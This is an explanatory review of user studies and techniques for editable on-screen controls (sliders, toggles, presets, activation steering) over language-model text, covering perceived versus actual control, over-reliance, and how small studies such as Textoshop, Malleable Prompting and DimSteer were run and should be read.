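# Editable controls for language-model text: what user studies show about control and over-reliance

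## What the controls are, and what control and over-reliance mean

A language model produces text in reply to a written request, called a prompt. Most people steer a model only by typing what they want in ordinary language, reading the result and typing again. Many writing tools and chatbots now also have editable controls, which are on-screen elements such as sliders, menus and buttons that change the text without a newly typed instruction. Researchers who study these controls ask whether people get the text they want, feel in charge of it, notice what a control has changed, and accept too much of what the model writes.

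Suppose an office manager asks a model for an email to her landlord about a broken boiler. The draft begins "Hi Tom, any chance someone could look at the boiler by Friday?", which is too chatty for a landlord she has never met. Instead of typing "more formal", she drags a slider marked Formality from 3 to 5 on a seven-point scale. The new draft reads "Dear Mr Ellis, I would be grateful if you would arrange a repair of the boiler at your earliest convenience." The tone is now right, but the Friday deadline is gone. This is a side effect, meaning a change that the control's label does not describe.

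### Kinds of control

A slider sets a degree, a toggle switches something on or off, a dropdown offers a list of alternatives, and a stepper changes a count, for instance from two paragraphs to three. A preset button applies one named change at a click. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Words to Widgets for Controllable LLM Generation*, describe a research prototype that turns phrases in a user's prompt into sliders, toggles, dropdowns and steppers. They sort what people ask for in prompts into five properties, and the right control depends on the kind of value a property takes. For example, a slider suits "funny" because humor is a matter of degree, and a toggle suits a comparison table because the text either includes one or doesn't.

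| Property | What the user might want | Controls that fit |
|---|---|---|
| Tone | funnier; professional | slider, dropdown |
| Length | three paragraphs; more concise | stepper, slider |
| Audience | for experts; for a small child | dropdown, toggle |
| Format | bullet points; a poem | toggle, dropdown |
| Content | no jargon; include references | toggle, dropdown |

Designers also combine controls. Shape of AI's *Parameters*, an entry in a catalogue of interface patterns, describes a grid that joins two sliders, which allows a finer balance but makes the screen more complicated. It also covers presets that bundle several settings under one name, such as "draft" or "publish", and advises designers to let users see which settings a preset changes. It warns that most users will never touch such controls, so the default setting largely determines the output they get.

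In widely used products, the controls are mostly buttons and short menus. Gmail comes closest to the office manager's case. According to Google's help pages, a writer who has a draft from its "Help me write" feature can press Formalize, Friendly or Shorten, or type an instruction, and can move between versions with Undo and Redo. Before July 2026, Gmail offered only presets for refining a draft, according to Google's *New refinement capabilities allow custom editing with Help me write in Gmail* (2026). Apple's *Use Writing Tools to write, improve, and summarize content on Mac* describes similar controls, with Friendly, Professional and Concise buttons and a "Describe a change" option. In Microsoft's Outlook, users can choose length and tone from a dropdown or enter a new prompt.

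ChatGPT's settings, by contrast, mainly govern how the chatbot talks to the user. A dropdown labeled "Base style and tone" offers a default and six named personalities, including Professional, Friendly and Cynical. Other menus adjust single traits. OpenAI announced them in December 2025, according to Engadget's *You can now tweak how warm and enthusiastic ChatGPT's responses are*. OpenAI's *Characteristics in ChatGPT* lists warmth, enthusiasm, headers and lists, and emojis, each with the choices More, Default and Less. OpenAI says choosing Less for warmth is meant to make the tone more neutral without changing the length or completeness of responses. It also notes that a personality does not control every type of content. An email draft will follow the user's instructions and the context instead, so an office manager who chose Professional could still get an email that opens with "Hi Tom".

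These settings also outlast the task the user chose them for. Adobe's *Customize AI responses* describes separate Style, Tone and Format menus for the company's AI Assistant. The choices stay active across chats until the user changes them, and reopening an old chat does not restore its earlier settings. Adobe adds that the menus do not always override explicit instructions. So a user may be reading text shaped by a choice she made last week for a different task, or text in which a typed instruction overrode the menu.

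Some makers are removing controls. 9to5Google reported that Google's Gemini app once had options to make a response shorter, longer, simpler, more casual or more professional. Google's *Regenerate or modify responses from Gemini Apps* now tells users to regenerate the response or keep chatting. Anthropic has announced that it will remove the styles menu from its chatbot Claude, along with the Concise, Explanatory and Formal presets. According to Anthropic's *Styles are moving to skills*, users' own styles will become "skills", which users switch on and then call up by typing a command.

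None of these menus has a slider with many positions like the one in Zhang and colleagues' prototype, so findings about sliders may not hold for the three or four buttons that most people see.

### The two gulfs

The case for such controls rests on *Direct Manipulation Interfaces* (Hutchins, Hollan and Norman, 1985), which describes two gaps between a person and a machine. The gulf of execution lies between what the person wants and the commands the system accepts. The gulf of evaluation lies between what the system displays and what the person needs to know to judge whether the goal has been met. The paper illustrates the second gulf with an operator who wants to control how fast the water level in a tank rises. The meter shows only the current level, so she has to watch it over time and work out the rate in her head. A dial that showed the rate directly would spare her that effort.

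Zhang and colleagues find both gulfs in prompting. In execution, people often start without a clear preference, and when they have one, they struggle to express its degree, writing "more concise" and then "not that concise". In evaluation, instructions accumulate over a long chat until users can't tell which one caused which difference between drafts. The office manager has a mild form of this second problem after a single step, because she has to compare two emails line by line to work out what the slider did.

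Direct manipulation is the older remedy for both gulfs. The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman (1983), in *Direct Manipulation*, used the term for systems that keep the object of interest in view and let people act on it directly, in quick, small, reversible steps, instead of through command syntax. His favorite example was driving. To go left, the driver turns the wheel left and watches the view change. Shneiderman asked readers to imagine typing LEFT 30 DEGREES instead, then a second command to check the car's position. Hutchins and colleagues explain the appeal by contrasting two metaphors for an interface. One is a conversation, in which the user tells an intermediary what should happen. The other is a model world, in which the user acts on things that behave like the objects they represent.

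A formality slider fits this description only in part. It replaces a typed command, and the user can undo a change if the tool keeps earlier versions. But unlike a steering wheel, which only turns the car, the slider sends its setting to a model that interprets it and may rewrite every sentence, including those with no bearing on formality. A small move of the slider can change the text a lot. In Hutchins and colleagues' terms, the slider looks like a model world but works like a conversation in which the user can make very few requests.

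A slider is therefore likely to help more with execution than with evaluation. Setting formality to 5 is easier than describing the degree of formality in words, but the user can't see from the slider what else has changed in the text. That requires another display, such as a diff view, which marks the words added and removed between two versions, or an attribution highlight, which marks the words that a given control made more or less likely. Zhang and colleagues built an attribution highlight into their prototype.

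Hutchins and colleagues also described drawbacks. An interface language designed for a particular task makes that task easy to specify, but makes wishes outside its vocabulary hard or impossible to express. For example, one of Google's sample typed instructions for Gmail is "Mention the Friday deadline", which no tone button could carry out. Direct manipulation also leaves precision to the user and doesn't help someone who does not know what she wants. They also worried that people come to think in the terms the interface provides, so that some intentions never arise. Their argument was about interfaces in general, and extending it to text controls is conjecture, but a writer who always chooses between Formalize, Friendly and Shorten might stop wanting an email that is both firm and kind.

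### What studies measure

Studies of editable controls report several outcomes that are easy to run together, and the boiler email shows how they differ.

Perceived control is how far users say they determined the output, usually on a scale from 1 to 7. The office manager might answer 6. Actual control is how closely the output follows the setting or target the user chose, which is measured by scoring the text itself. If she set formality to 5 and independent readers also rated the email 5, her actual control over formality was high, regardless of how much control she felt she had. Oversight means noticing, checking and correcting what the model wrote before using it. In this example, she would need to spot the missing deadline and put it back. Reliance is using the output as given. Over-reliance is using wrong or unsuitable output that the user should have rejected or corrected. Sending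 the new draft unchanged is over-reliance if she needs the boiler working by Friday, but only reliance if the date doesn't matter to her.

Each of these can change without the others changing. A slider that isn't connected to the model would give users no actual control, but some might still report that they had shaped the result. A developer can also improve the model behind a slider without changing the interface, so that texts follow the setting more closely but users' ratings stay the same. Oversight can rise with no change in reliance. If two people each send ten sound drafts, one after reading them all carefully and the other without reading any, both have relied on the model every time and neither has over-relied. The difference in oversight would show only if a draft were faulty.

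Suppose a model writes ten drafts and three contain an error. If a user sends two of those three without changing them, she over-relies in 67% of the cases where over-reliance was possible. If she also rejects one of the seven correct drafts, she under-relies in 14% of the cases where under-reliance was possible. The table compares her with two other users who also send eight of the ten drafts.

| User | Faulty drafts sent, of 3 | Sound drafts sent, of 7 | Reliance | Over-reliance | Under-reliance |
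|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 7 | 80% | 33% | 0% |
| B | 2 | 6 | 80% | 67% | 14% |
| C | 3 | 5 | 80% | 100% | 29% |

All three users accept 80% of drafts overall, though A catches most of the errors and C catches none. A study that reports only how often people accepted the model's text therefore cannot distinguish them. The choice of denominator matters too. User B's two faulty emails are 67% of the faulty drafts, 25% of the emails she sent and 20% of everything the model wrote. The first figure describes her judgment, while the last also depends on how often the model errs. If only one draft in a hundred were faulty, the same habits would lead her to send about seven faulty emails for every thousand drafts.

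This calculation requires agreement on which drafts are faulty. Readers will easily agree that a draft is faulty if it leaves out a deadline, but sensible readers will differ on whether an email is slightly too stiff for Mr Ellis. Over-reliance is therefore easier to measure on tasks with right answers than on the matters of tone that most sliders adjust.

### How to read a small study

In a within-subjects study, every participant uses both versions, such as a slider and a plain chat box, and the researchers compare each person's results across the two. This keeps differences in how generously people rate from distorting the comparison. However, using the first version can affect results on the second through practice or fatigue. Researchers usually have half the participants start with each version, which balances these effects between the conditions without removing them. Participants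 may also guess which version the researchers built, because they see both. In a between-subjects study, each person uses only one version. This avoids carryover effects, but differences between people add noise to the comparison, so the study needs many more participants than a within-subjects study. A between-subjects design is often better for studying oversight, because a participant who has caught one planted error will look for the next.

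Ratings from 12 to 20 people support only limited claims because the margins of error are wide. If the difference between a person's two ratings on a seven-point scale has a standard deviation of 1.5 points across people, a within-subjects study with 12 participants estimates the average difference with a 95% margin of error of about 0.95 points either way. With 20 participants, the margin is about 0.7 points. An 80% chance of detecting a true average difference of half a point would require about 73 people. In a between-subjects study with two groups of six and the same standard deviation within each group, the margin grows to about 1.9 points, nearly a third of the scale.

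In a within-subjects study by Zhang and colleagues, 12 participants rated how well they could convey what they wanted. The controls averaged 6.00 and plain prompting 4.75, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = .141). The paper describes these ratings as similar, but 1.25 points is a large gap for such a scale, and it is safer to conclude that 12 participants were too few to establish whether it was real. The survey's 11 items also contributed to the uncertainty. If 11 independent items are tested at the usual 5% threshold and no real differences exist, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 43%. Zhang and colleagues rightly corrected for multiple testing, but such a correction makes real differences easier to miss.

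These 12 participants were between 24 and 37 years old, were recruited through social networks and word of mouth, and used language models for writing every day. Their sessions lasted about 90 minutes. Their ratings are weak evidence of how a first-time user would respond, or of how anyone would use a slider for real emails in the third month, after the novelty has worn off.

Small studies are much better at finding problems than at estimating how common they are. If a control confuses one user in four, the chance that it will confuse at least one of twelve participants is about 97%. But if none of the twelve is confused, the control could still confuse as many as one user in five.

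## How moving a control changes the text

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Its layers turn the prompt and the text so far into long lists of numbers, which the model uses to compute a probability for every possible next token. The software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. A slider can change the prompt, the numbers inside the model or the final probabilities. Where it acts affects how closely the text follows the slider and which models a developer can use.

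### Writing the setting into the prompt

The simplest method turns the slider's position into words. *Textoshop* (Masson, Kim and Chevalier, 2025) describes a text editor modeled on drawing software, where a writer picks a tone as an illustrator picks a color. Sliders for formality, sentiment and complexity each have 11 settings, from 0 to 10. When the writer moves one, the software puts the setting into a ready-made prompt, sends it with the selected passage to OpenAI's GPT-4o, and replaces the passage with the reply. With an informal tone, "Alice was beginning to get very tired" becomes "Alice was totally wiped out".

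Putting the slider's value in the prompt works with any model that accepts text, and with any label. A Textoshop user can replace "formality" with "Shakespearean" and the slider will still have some effect. But the number has no fixed meaning. If the prompt includes "formality: 2/7", the model has to infer from its training how formal that is, and it may treat 4/7 and 5/7 alike.

The problem is easiest to see with length because software can count words. Masson and colleagues found GPT-4o unreliable when they asked it to resize a passage by a set number of words. They work around this by splitting the passage into sentences, requesting eight versions of each with slightly different word targets, and picking the combination closest to the target length. A three-sentence passage gives 512 combinations. Formality has no equally simple count, so a tone slider of this kind lacks such a check.

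Repeated edits can also lose details permanently if each rewrite starts from the previous one. The office manager could move her slider back from 5 to 3 and get a chatty email that still doesn't mention Friday. For changes of length, Textoshop avoids this by saving the original sentence and always rewriting from it.

### Reweighting word probabilities

Zhang and colleagues call their prototype Malleable Prompting. It keeps the words the user typed but changes how strongly they influence each token. Suppose the user types "Write a funny blog post comparing two phones" and turns "funny" into a slider. A large commercial model, GPT-5.3, splits the prompt into a task ("Write a blog post comparing two phones") and an attribute ("Be funny"). A smaller model, Qwen3-8B, then writes the post. Before each token it calculates the probabilities twice, once from the task alone and once from the task plus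 the attribute. The difference between the two is the attribute's influence on that token:

F = log p(token, with "funny") − log p(token, without "funny")

F is positive for tokens that "funny" makes more likely, negative for those it makes less likely, and zero for those it doesn't affect. The slider supplies a multiplier, λ (lambda):

log p(token, at setting λ) = log p(token, without "funny") + λ × F

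The software then rescales the results so that the probabilities add up to 1. At λ = 0, the attribute has no effect. At λ = 1, the result is what the model would have written if the user had typed "funny". Above 1, the method exaggerates the difference the word makes.

In a simple example, the next word can only be a joking word or a plain word. The joking word has a probability of 0.10 without "funny" and 0.20 with it, so the plain word has a probability of 0.90 without it and 0.80 with it. Raising λ by 1 multiplies the joking word's weight by 0.20/0.10 = 2 and the plain word's weight by 0.80/0.90 ≈ 0.89.

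| λ | Weight of joking word | Weight of plain word | Probability of joking word |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.40 | 0.71 | 0.36 |
| 3 | 0.80 | 0.63 | 0.56 |

With the slider at its maximum, the model chooses the joking word more than half the time, whereas typing "funny" would give that word only a one-in-five chance. The slider has this effect at every token, so the effect builds up quickly over a paragraph.

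The slider has seven positions, for λ from 0 to 3 in steps of 0.5. The office manager's move from 3 to 5 would raise λ from 1 to 2. Toggles use the same formula but allow only λ values of 0 and 1. For dropdowns and steppers, Zhang and colleagues edited the prompt instead, because a choice such as "three paragraphs" has to hold exactly. Two controls side by side on the screen may therefore change the text by different methods.

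Reweighting amplifies whatever the model associates with a word, including things the user didn't have in mind. It should leave unrelated content alone. If "Friday" is equally likely with and without "formal", its F is zero and the slider doesn't push it either way. But if the model tends to leave out blunt deadlines when it writes formally, F for "Friday" is negative, and raising λ makes the omission more likely. Early changes also affect later text, since each new token depends on the ones before it.

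Zhang and colleagues print sample outputs that illustrate this. In one set, the model explains what a language model is at increasing levels of "playful". The plainest version includes a warning that such a model "may sometimes produce incorrect or biased information". The three more playful versions, one with a super-smart librarian and another with a gossip squad, omit the warning. Zhang and colleagues describe the content as preserved, which is true of the general explanation but not of the warning.

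When several sliders are active, the software measures each attribute's influence separately against the bare task and adds the results, so attributes that favor the same words reinforce each other. If "playful" also doubled the joking word's chance from 0.10 to 0.20, setting both sliders to λ = 1 would raise it to 0.36, the same as setting "funny" alone to 2. A user who wants slightly funny, slightly playful text could therefore get much more of both qualities than intended.

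Reweighting also takes more computation than ordinary generation, which runs the model once per token. Reweighting runs it once for each active slider or toggle, plus two more times, so four sliders require six runs per token. The software can do these runs in parallel, so the user doesn't wait six times as long.

### How reweighting compares with numeric prompts

Zhang and colleagues tested actual control by comparing how reweighting and numeric prompts changed the text itself. Using 35 style attributes and 100 writing requests from real chatbot logs, they had Qwen3-8B write texts at seven intensity levels with one, two or three attributes active. The numeric prompts followed Textoshop and contained instructions such as "formality: 2/7". GPT-5-mini then rated how strongly each text showed each attribute, from 1 to 7.

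The main result is the slope, the average rise in the rating for each one-level rise in the setting. A slope of 1 would be ideal, and 0 would mean the control had no effect. The slope averaged 0.61 for reweighting and 0.32 for numeric prompts. Over the full range from 1 to 7, the rating would rise by about 3.7 points with reweighting and 1.9 with numeric prompts, where 6 would be ideal. Ratings from a second judge, GPT-5.4, gave similar slopes of 0.58 and 0.31.

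The results varied widely between attributes. By GPT-5.4's ratings, reweighting raised the slope for "tense" from 0.10 to 0.99 and for "anger" from 0.17 to 0.81. It did no better than prompting for five of the 35 attributes, including some that people would plausibly want in an email. The slope for "friendly" fell from 0.34 to 0.10 and for "warmth" from 0.40 to 0.25. For "generous" it was slightly negative, so turning the slider up made the text a little less generous. Reweighting's slope also fell when more attributes were active, from 0.74 with one to 0.43 with three, though the slope for numeric prompts fell too, from 0.45 to 0.26.

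The test covered a wider range than the slider that users got. Its seven levels set λ to −10, −6.7, −3.3, 0, 3.3, 6.7 and 10. The ratings rose until λ reached about 3.3 and then leveled off. Some leveling is inevitable because a probability can't exceed 1, and at λ = 10 the joking word in the example above would already have a probability of 99.7%. Zhang and colleagues therefore capped the slider at 3. They also dropped negative values, which push an attribute below its level in an ordinary draft, because users would find them hard to interpret. So all seven positions on the finished slider fit between the test's levels of 0 and 3.3. The slope of 0.61 shows that λ has a strong effect over a wide range, but not that moving from position 3 to 4 changes the text as much as moving from 5 to 6.

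The model judge's ratings are imprecise. Three of the researchers rated 126 of the texts, and their agreement with the judge was κ = 0.41, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Random errors largely average out over thousands of texts, but a consistent bias would not. If the judge gives high marks to texts full of exclamation marks, for example, it will favor a method that exaggerates, even where a human reader would find the result overdone.

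Qwen3-8B is a small model, and a larger one may follow "formality: 2/7" more closely. That would narrow the gap, but the test can't show by how much.

### Activation steering

Activation steering changes the model's activations while leaving the prompt the same. The activations, also called the hidden state, are a list of thousands of numbers that represents the current token at each layer. Researchers have found that some properties of the text correspond roughly to directions in the space of these activations. If the activations for formal texts differ from those for casual texts in a consistent way, adding that difference while the model writes should make its output more formal.

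Bo, Xu and colleagues (2026) used this method for recommendations in *Steerable Chatbots*. Their sliders mostly change content, for example from budget to luxury restaurants. To find a direction, they had GPT-4o write 50 to 80 sample replies for each end of a scale. On the scale from children to adults, the samples for children included science museums and petting zoos, and those for adults included rooftop bars and wine tastings. They fed these samples to the model they wanted to steer, recorded its activations and trained a simple classifier to tell the two sets apart. The classifier's weights form the direction v. Steering changes the hidden state h to h + d × v, where d comes from the slider. A developer can compute v once and reuse it for every user.

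Mallavarapu and Gu (2026), in *DimSteer*, describe a writing tool whose sliders also scale the push to the size of the hidden state:

h′ = h + ‖h‖ Σ αₖvₖ

Here h is the model's hidden state for the current token at layer 21, and h′ is that state after steering. Each vₖ is the direction for slider k, scaled to a length of 1, and αₖ is that slider's setting, from −1.5 to 1.5. Σ adds up the contributions of all the sliders. ‖h‖ is the length of h, so αₖ sets the size of each slider's push relative to that length.

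Suppose the model's state h has two numbers instead of thousands, h = (3, 4), so its length is 5, and a slider has the direction (1, 0). At α = 0.5, the software adds 0.5 × 5 × (1, 0) = (2.5, 0), and the new state is (5.5, 4). At the slider's limit of α = 1.5, it adds (7.5, 0), which is longer than the original state. The limit applies to each slider separately, so two sliders at full strength can change the state even more.

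Mallavarapu and Gu tried settings from −3 to 3, read the results and set the limit at 1.5, the point up to which the text stayed fluent and on task. They also compared six layers and found that those from 18 to 24 gave the best balance between a visible effect and readable text. Adjusting other layers tended either to have too little effect or to make the output unstable.

Bo and colleagues measured the same trade-off on five models, using 30 real questions about matters such as travel and gifts. They scored each reply by whether it resembled Yelp reviews of, say, expensive or cheap places. Within a certain range, the expressed preference rose almost linearly with the steering strength, but outside that range the text deteriorated faster than the preference grew. The usable range was about −10 to 10 for two models and −30 to 30 for the other three, so a developer has to set the scale separately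 for each model. Users of the prototype saw a slider from −100 to 100, which the software mapped onto the usable range. In the main experiments, the researchers steered only one preference at a time, partly because too much steering made the models unstable.

This kind of slider can also conflict with what the user types. Bo and colleagues added a stated preference to the questions while steering the model. For cost, the typed preference made a statistically significant difference in only one of the five models, Google's gemma-2-9b-it, which they therefore chose for their user study. In the other four, typing a request for somewhere cheap might have had little effect on a reply that the slider was pushing toward luxury.

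These results use a different yardstick from the slopes for reweighting, so they don't show which of the two methods gives finer control.

### How DimSteer finds its sliders

DimSteer derives its sliders from variation in the model's own drafts, whereas Malleable Prompting starts from a phrase and Steerable Chatbots from a scale that a developer has chosen. For each prompt, Mallavarapu and Gu have Qwen3.5-4B write 30 drafts with some randomness in word choice. They average the layer-21 activations over each draft to get a single point in a space of thousands of dimensions. Principal component analysis, a standard statistical method, then finds the line along which the 30 points spread out most, then the line at right angles to it that captures the most remaining spread, and so on. The software keeps up to three of these lines as sliders.

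The sliders have no names at this stage, so the software gives three drafts from each end of a line to another model, Llama-3-8B, which labels the property in one or two words and identifies which end has more of it. For an urgent message about a crashed system, the sliders were Urgency, Formality and Directness. For a description of a night market, they were Vivid, Sensational and Atmosphere. The mathematics guarantees that the lines are at right angles, but the labels can still overlap in meaning, as Vivid and Sensational seem to. A slider with a wrong label still works, but the label misleads the person moving it.

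The method can find only properties that already vary across the model's drafts. If all 30 drafts of a complaint are polite, politeness won't appear as a slider, even if the writer wants to be blunt. DimSteer therefore also lets users name their own sliders. Llama-3-8B writes contrasting descriptions of the property, Qwen3.5-4B generates text for both, and the average difference in activations becomes the new direction. This resembles the approach in *Steerable Chatbots*, except that the software does it on request, in about 19 seconds.

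*Sampling Reveals Style* (Mallavarapu and Gu, 2026) tested whether the discovered sliders match what people want. The researchers asked eight people which "magic sliders" they would like for each of 20 prompts, collected 245 different requests, and compared these with the labels of the top two directions for each prompt. On Qwen3.5-4B, 72.8% of the discovered directions matched something people had asked for (the precision), and on average the directions covered 43.6% of what a person had requested (the recall). The recall could not have exceeded 51.7%, because people named 3.9 sliders per prompt on average and the system offered only two.

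The criterion for a match is fairly generous. The researchers used software to score how close two labels are in meaning and accepted any score above 0.65, so "Snarkiness" could match "Sarcasm". A stricter threshold lowered the precision, but requiring identical words would be unfair because people use different terms for the same wish.

When Mallavarapu and Gu ran the same analysis on a numerical summary of the finished texts instead of the activations, precision fell to 38.4%, and the directions mostly reflected length and shared vocabulary. The activations therefore contain information that is hard to get from the surface of the text. But the method depends heavily on the model. With DeepSeek-7B-Chat, precision was only 35.3%, because the drafts varied mainly in structure rather than style.

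Matching labels shows only that the system proposes sensible names. To check whether the sliders do what the names suggest, people read texts steered toward the two ends of each direction and rated how well the label described the difference. Of these ratings, 75.6% were 4 or 5 out of 5. This is decent evidence about the extremes, but it doesn't show how the positions in between behave or whether other properties of the text changed too.

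DimSteer also differs from the tested version in some details. It reads layer 21 instead of the second-to-last layer, keeps up to three directions instead of two, and scales each push to the size of the hidden state. The figures are better evidence for the general approach than for any particular slider a DimSteer user sees.

### Why the prototypes run on small models

| Method | What the software must be able to do | Model that wrote the text |
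|---|---|---|
| Setting in the prompt | Send and receive text | GPT-4o (Masson and colleagues) |
| Reweighting | Read the probabilities at every step and choose the token | Qwen3-8B (Zhang and colleagues) |
| Activation steering | Read and change the hidden state during generation | gemma-2-9b-it (Bo and colleagues); Qwen3.5-4B (Mallavarapu and Gu) |

Developers who use a commercial model over the internet can normally only send and receive text, which is enough for numeric prompts. Reweighting requires the full set of probabilities before each token, and activation steering requires access to the hidden state. Bo and colleagues note that they could not use closed models for this reason. Researchers outside the large AI companies therefore use models they can download and run themselves. The models in these prototypes had 4 to 9 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training),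 which makes them far smaller than those behind commercial chatbots.

Modest hardware slowed DimSteer. It ran on a single graphics processor in Google Colab, a cloud computing service, and took about 15 seconds to produce a draft after each slider change, whereas Shneiderman's steering wheel responds at once. Writers who have to wait that long after every adjustment are likely to try fewer of them, which could make a slider look less useful in a study than it would be in a faster product.

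Model size could bias results in the other direction. In each of these user studies, people also tried plain prompting on the same small model. This is a fair comparison of the two interfaces, but a small model may follow typed instructions poorly, which would make a slider that bypasses them look better than it would beside a strong chatbot. Bo and colleagues call their prompting condition a relatively weak baseline.

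Companies such as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic can still steer their own models, because they have full access to the models' probabilities and activations. Their obstacles would be the extra computing, the loss of quality at strong settings, and the work of finding a usable range again for every new model.

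## Adjusting a preference the user can already name

The office manager already knows that she wants her boiler email to say the same thing in a more formal tone. Several studies gave people a similar goal, a target tone or length, and compared controls with a chat window. People who used the controls usually felt more successful and more in charge. Only one of the text studies also scored the finished texts against the goal, and in that study the texts improved much less than people's sense of success and control.

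### Speed and effort

Masson and colleagues tested Textoshop over video calls with 12 people who wrote often. Each person did four editing tasks in Textoshop and four similar ones in an ordinary text editor with a copy of ChatGPT built in. They had up to four minutes per task. In the chat condition they could also edit by hand and open any other software, though only one person did.

In the task on length, people shortened and lengthened parts of a novel's summary, for example by stretching a sentence until it filled exactly two lines. In Textoshop they did this by dragging the edge of the passage. In the task on tone, they changed how one character in a dialogue sounded and then tried at least four versions of another character's last line. For this they had three tone sliders and a color wheel that moves all three at once. The remaining tasks, merging fragments of text and filling in an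 email template, tested features that have little to do with sliders.

People took an average of 2 minutes 23 seconds per task with Textoshop and 3 minutes 19 seconds with chat. They rated their own success at 4.6 out of 5 with Textoshop and 3.9 with chat. On the System Usability Scale, a standard 100-point questionnaire, Textoshop scored 90 and chat scored 69.

The saving was largest for changing length, at 89 seconds, but not all of it came from the interface. Textoshop works around GPT-4o's trouble with word counts, while chat users had to ask the model for a length directly. A chatbot could use the same workaround. The tone task is a cleaner comparison because both interfaces relied on a plain prompt to the same model, and the saving was 41 seconds. No one checked the finished texts in either task, so a participant who felt successful may still have missed the target tone.

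Four of the 12 participants preferred chat for exploring variations of a text. One explained that the chat window showed the variations separately, whereas Textoshop changed the text itself. Others had trouble seeing what had changed. Textoshop animates each edit for about a second, shrinking deleted letters in red and growing new ones in green. One participant said the animation disappeared too quickly to notice the changes. Another wanted to see the versions side by side, and pointed out that changes in drawing software are immediately obvious. When participants later worked on their own texts, three kept the tool's edits on a separate layer, which they could hide to restore the original wording.

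*PromptCanvas* (Amin, Kühle and colleagues, 2025) describes a writing tool built from small cards. Each card has a label, such as tone, and a value that the user types or picks from the model's suggestions. The user drags cards onto a canvas and presses a button, and GPT-4o rewrites the draft to match them. In a lab study, 18 people wrote an email and a short story with this tool, and another email and story with a chat interface on the same model. PromptCanvas scored 82 out of 100 and the chat interface 62 on the Creativity Support Index, a questionnaire about matters such as enjoyment, exploration and whether the result was worth the effort. Sixteen of the 18 preferred PromptCanvas.

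The evidence that PromptCanvas saved effort is weaker. Amin and colleagues first reported that it lowered mental demand (1.89 against 3.06 on a seven-point scale) and frustration (1.28 against 2.17), and both differences were statistically significant. In a revised paper under the same title, Amin, Kühle and colleagues (2026) corrected for testing several ratings at once, and neither difference remained significant (p = .117 and .138). The differences may still be real, but the study's 18 participants were too few to establish them.

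Participants also typed far fewer prompts with PromptCanvas, 4 on average against 11 with chat, but this count leaves out clicks on the button that applies the cards. According to the logs in the revised paper, participants applied cards or prompts 10.7 times on average over the two tasks, compared with 11.2 prompts sent in chat. So they asked for almost as many rewrites with PromptCanvas as with chat, and mainly changed how they asked. They also created about 22 cards each, roughly two thirds of them from the system's suggestions. The higher creativity score may therefore reflect the ideas people received as much as the ease of adjusting ideas they already had.

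### Reproducing a target text

To measure whether people get the text they want, researchers need to know what that text is. Zhang and colleagues therefore showed each participant a finished text and asked for a version as close to it as possible. Researchers call this a Jeopardy evaluation, after the quiz show in which contestants see the answer and supply the question.

In one task, participants wrote an email about a project schedule change as an informal note to a colleague, a formal, persuasive message with bullet points to a manager, and an apology in short paragraphs to a client. In the other, they explained language models to three audiences, from tech-savvy users to middle-schoolers. Each of the 12 participants did one task with Malleable Prompting and the other with chat, and had 15 minutes for the three versions in each task. They could generate as many drafts as they liked but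 could not edit the text by hand.

Every target had four properties to match, such as recipient, formality, tone and format. A rater who didn't know which interface had produced each text gave it one point for each property it clearly had, and a second rater reviewed the scores. Texts made with the controls averaged 3.61 points and those made with chat 3.31 (p = .036). With 36 texts per interface, these averages mean that people missed 14 of the 144 properties with the controls and 25 with chat.

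Zhang and colleagues' result is the best evidence in these studies that controls help people get a text they have in mind. However, the improvement and the study were both small, and the researchers designed the target texts that counted as correct. But they wrote those targets with the help of the chat interface, so chat users weren't trying to match texts that only the controls could produce.

Participants adjusted sliders more than the other controls. In logs from the target tasks and a free writing session, sliders made up 52% of the controls they created but 86% of the adjustments they made. They adjusted each slider 2.4 times on average, compared with 0.5 times for each toggle. This fits the interviews, in which 11 of the 12 participants described moments when they couldn't put into words how much of a quality they wanted. One had asked the chat interface for a shorter text and complained,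 "I wanted 50%, but it compressed to 20%."

People may adjust a setting repeatedly because they are refining a text or because the first setting didn't produce what they wanted. A slider marked "professional" doesn't show how professional the text will be at its highest position. One participant tested the maximum first to find out, and said that the positions in between became meaningful only afterward. Zhang and colleagues treat this as a natural strategy with sliders, although they quote only one person describing it. The user has to generate and read a draft that she probably doesn't want.

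Eight participants preferred plain prompting for simple, well-defined tasks. Five typed a preference into the prompt when no control existed for it. A slider is therefore not always worthwhile for a preference the user can name. If the office manager wants a formal email and doesn't much mind how formal, typing "more formal" is about as easy as moving a slider. The slider becomes useful when the new draft is too stiff and she wants something between it and the original.

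### Why people felt so much more in control

Participants rated their sense of control at 6.25 out of 7 with Malleable Prompting and 4.08 with chat. The test statistic implies that all 12 rated it higher with Malleable Prompting. The table compares this gain with the gain in properties matched.

| Measure | Chat | Controls | Gain | Gain as share of the scale | Gain as share of the room for improvement |
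|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Properties matched (0 to 4) | 3.31 | 3.61 | 0.30 | 7.5% | 43% |
| Felt control (1 to 7) | 4.08 | 6.25 | 2.17 | 36% | 74% |

As a share of the scale, the gain in felt control is almost five times the gain in properties matched. That comparison exaggerates the gap because chat users already matched 83% of the properties and had little room to improve. As a share of the remaining room for improvement, the gain in felt control is about 1.7 times as large. Neither calculation puts the two gains on a common scale, because a point of felt control has no fixed value in properties matched. The gap is still large enough to need explaining.

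Some of it probably comes from the scoring. A yes-or-no mark for "formal" gives the same point to an email that is just formal enough and to one that matches the target exactly, so it misses the differences of degree that sliders are meant to control. In the separate test of the method, reweighting followed its settings more closely than numeric prompts did, so it had real effects that a yes-or-no mark could miss. The gain in outcome might have been larger if raters had judged how far each text was from the target on a seven-point scale.

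The small model is another likely cause, since chat users depended entirely on its ability to follow typed instructions. They could keep trying for 15 minutes, and the raters saw only the final texts. A participant who reached the target on the eighth attempt would score as well as one who reached it on the second, but would have good reason to report less control. If so, the greater sense of control reflects a real difference in the process, which might shrink with a stronger chatbot.

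The ban on editing by hand also made chat less useful than it normally is. Zhang and colleagues had a good reason for it, because participants could otherwise have typed out the target themselves. But a writer can usually change "Hi Tom" to "Dear Mr Ellis" in a few seconds, whereas these chat users had to send another instruction and risk changes elsewhere. Hand editing would probably have helped both groups, but chat users more, because they had more misses left to fix. In the Textoshop study, where chat users could edit by hand, the gain in self-rated success was smaller, at 18% of the scale rather than 36%, although the question was different.

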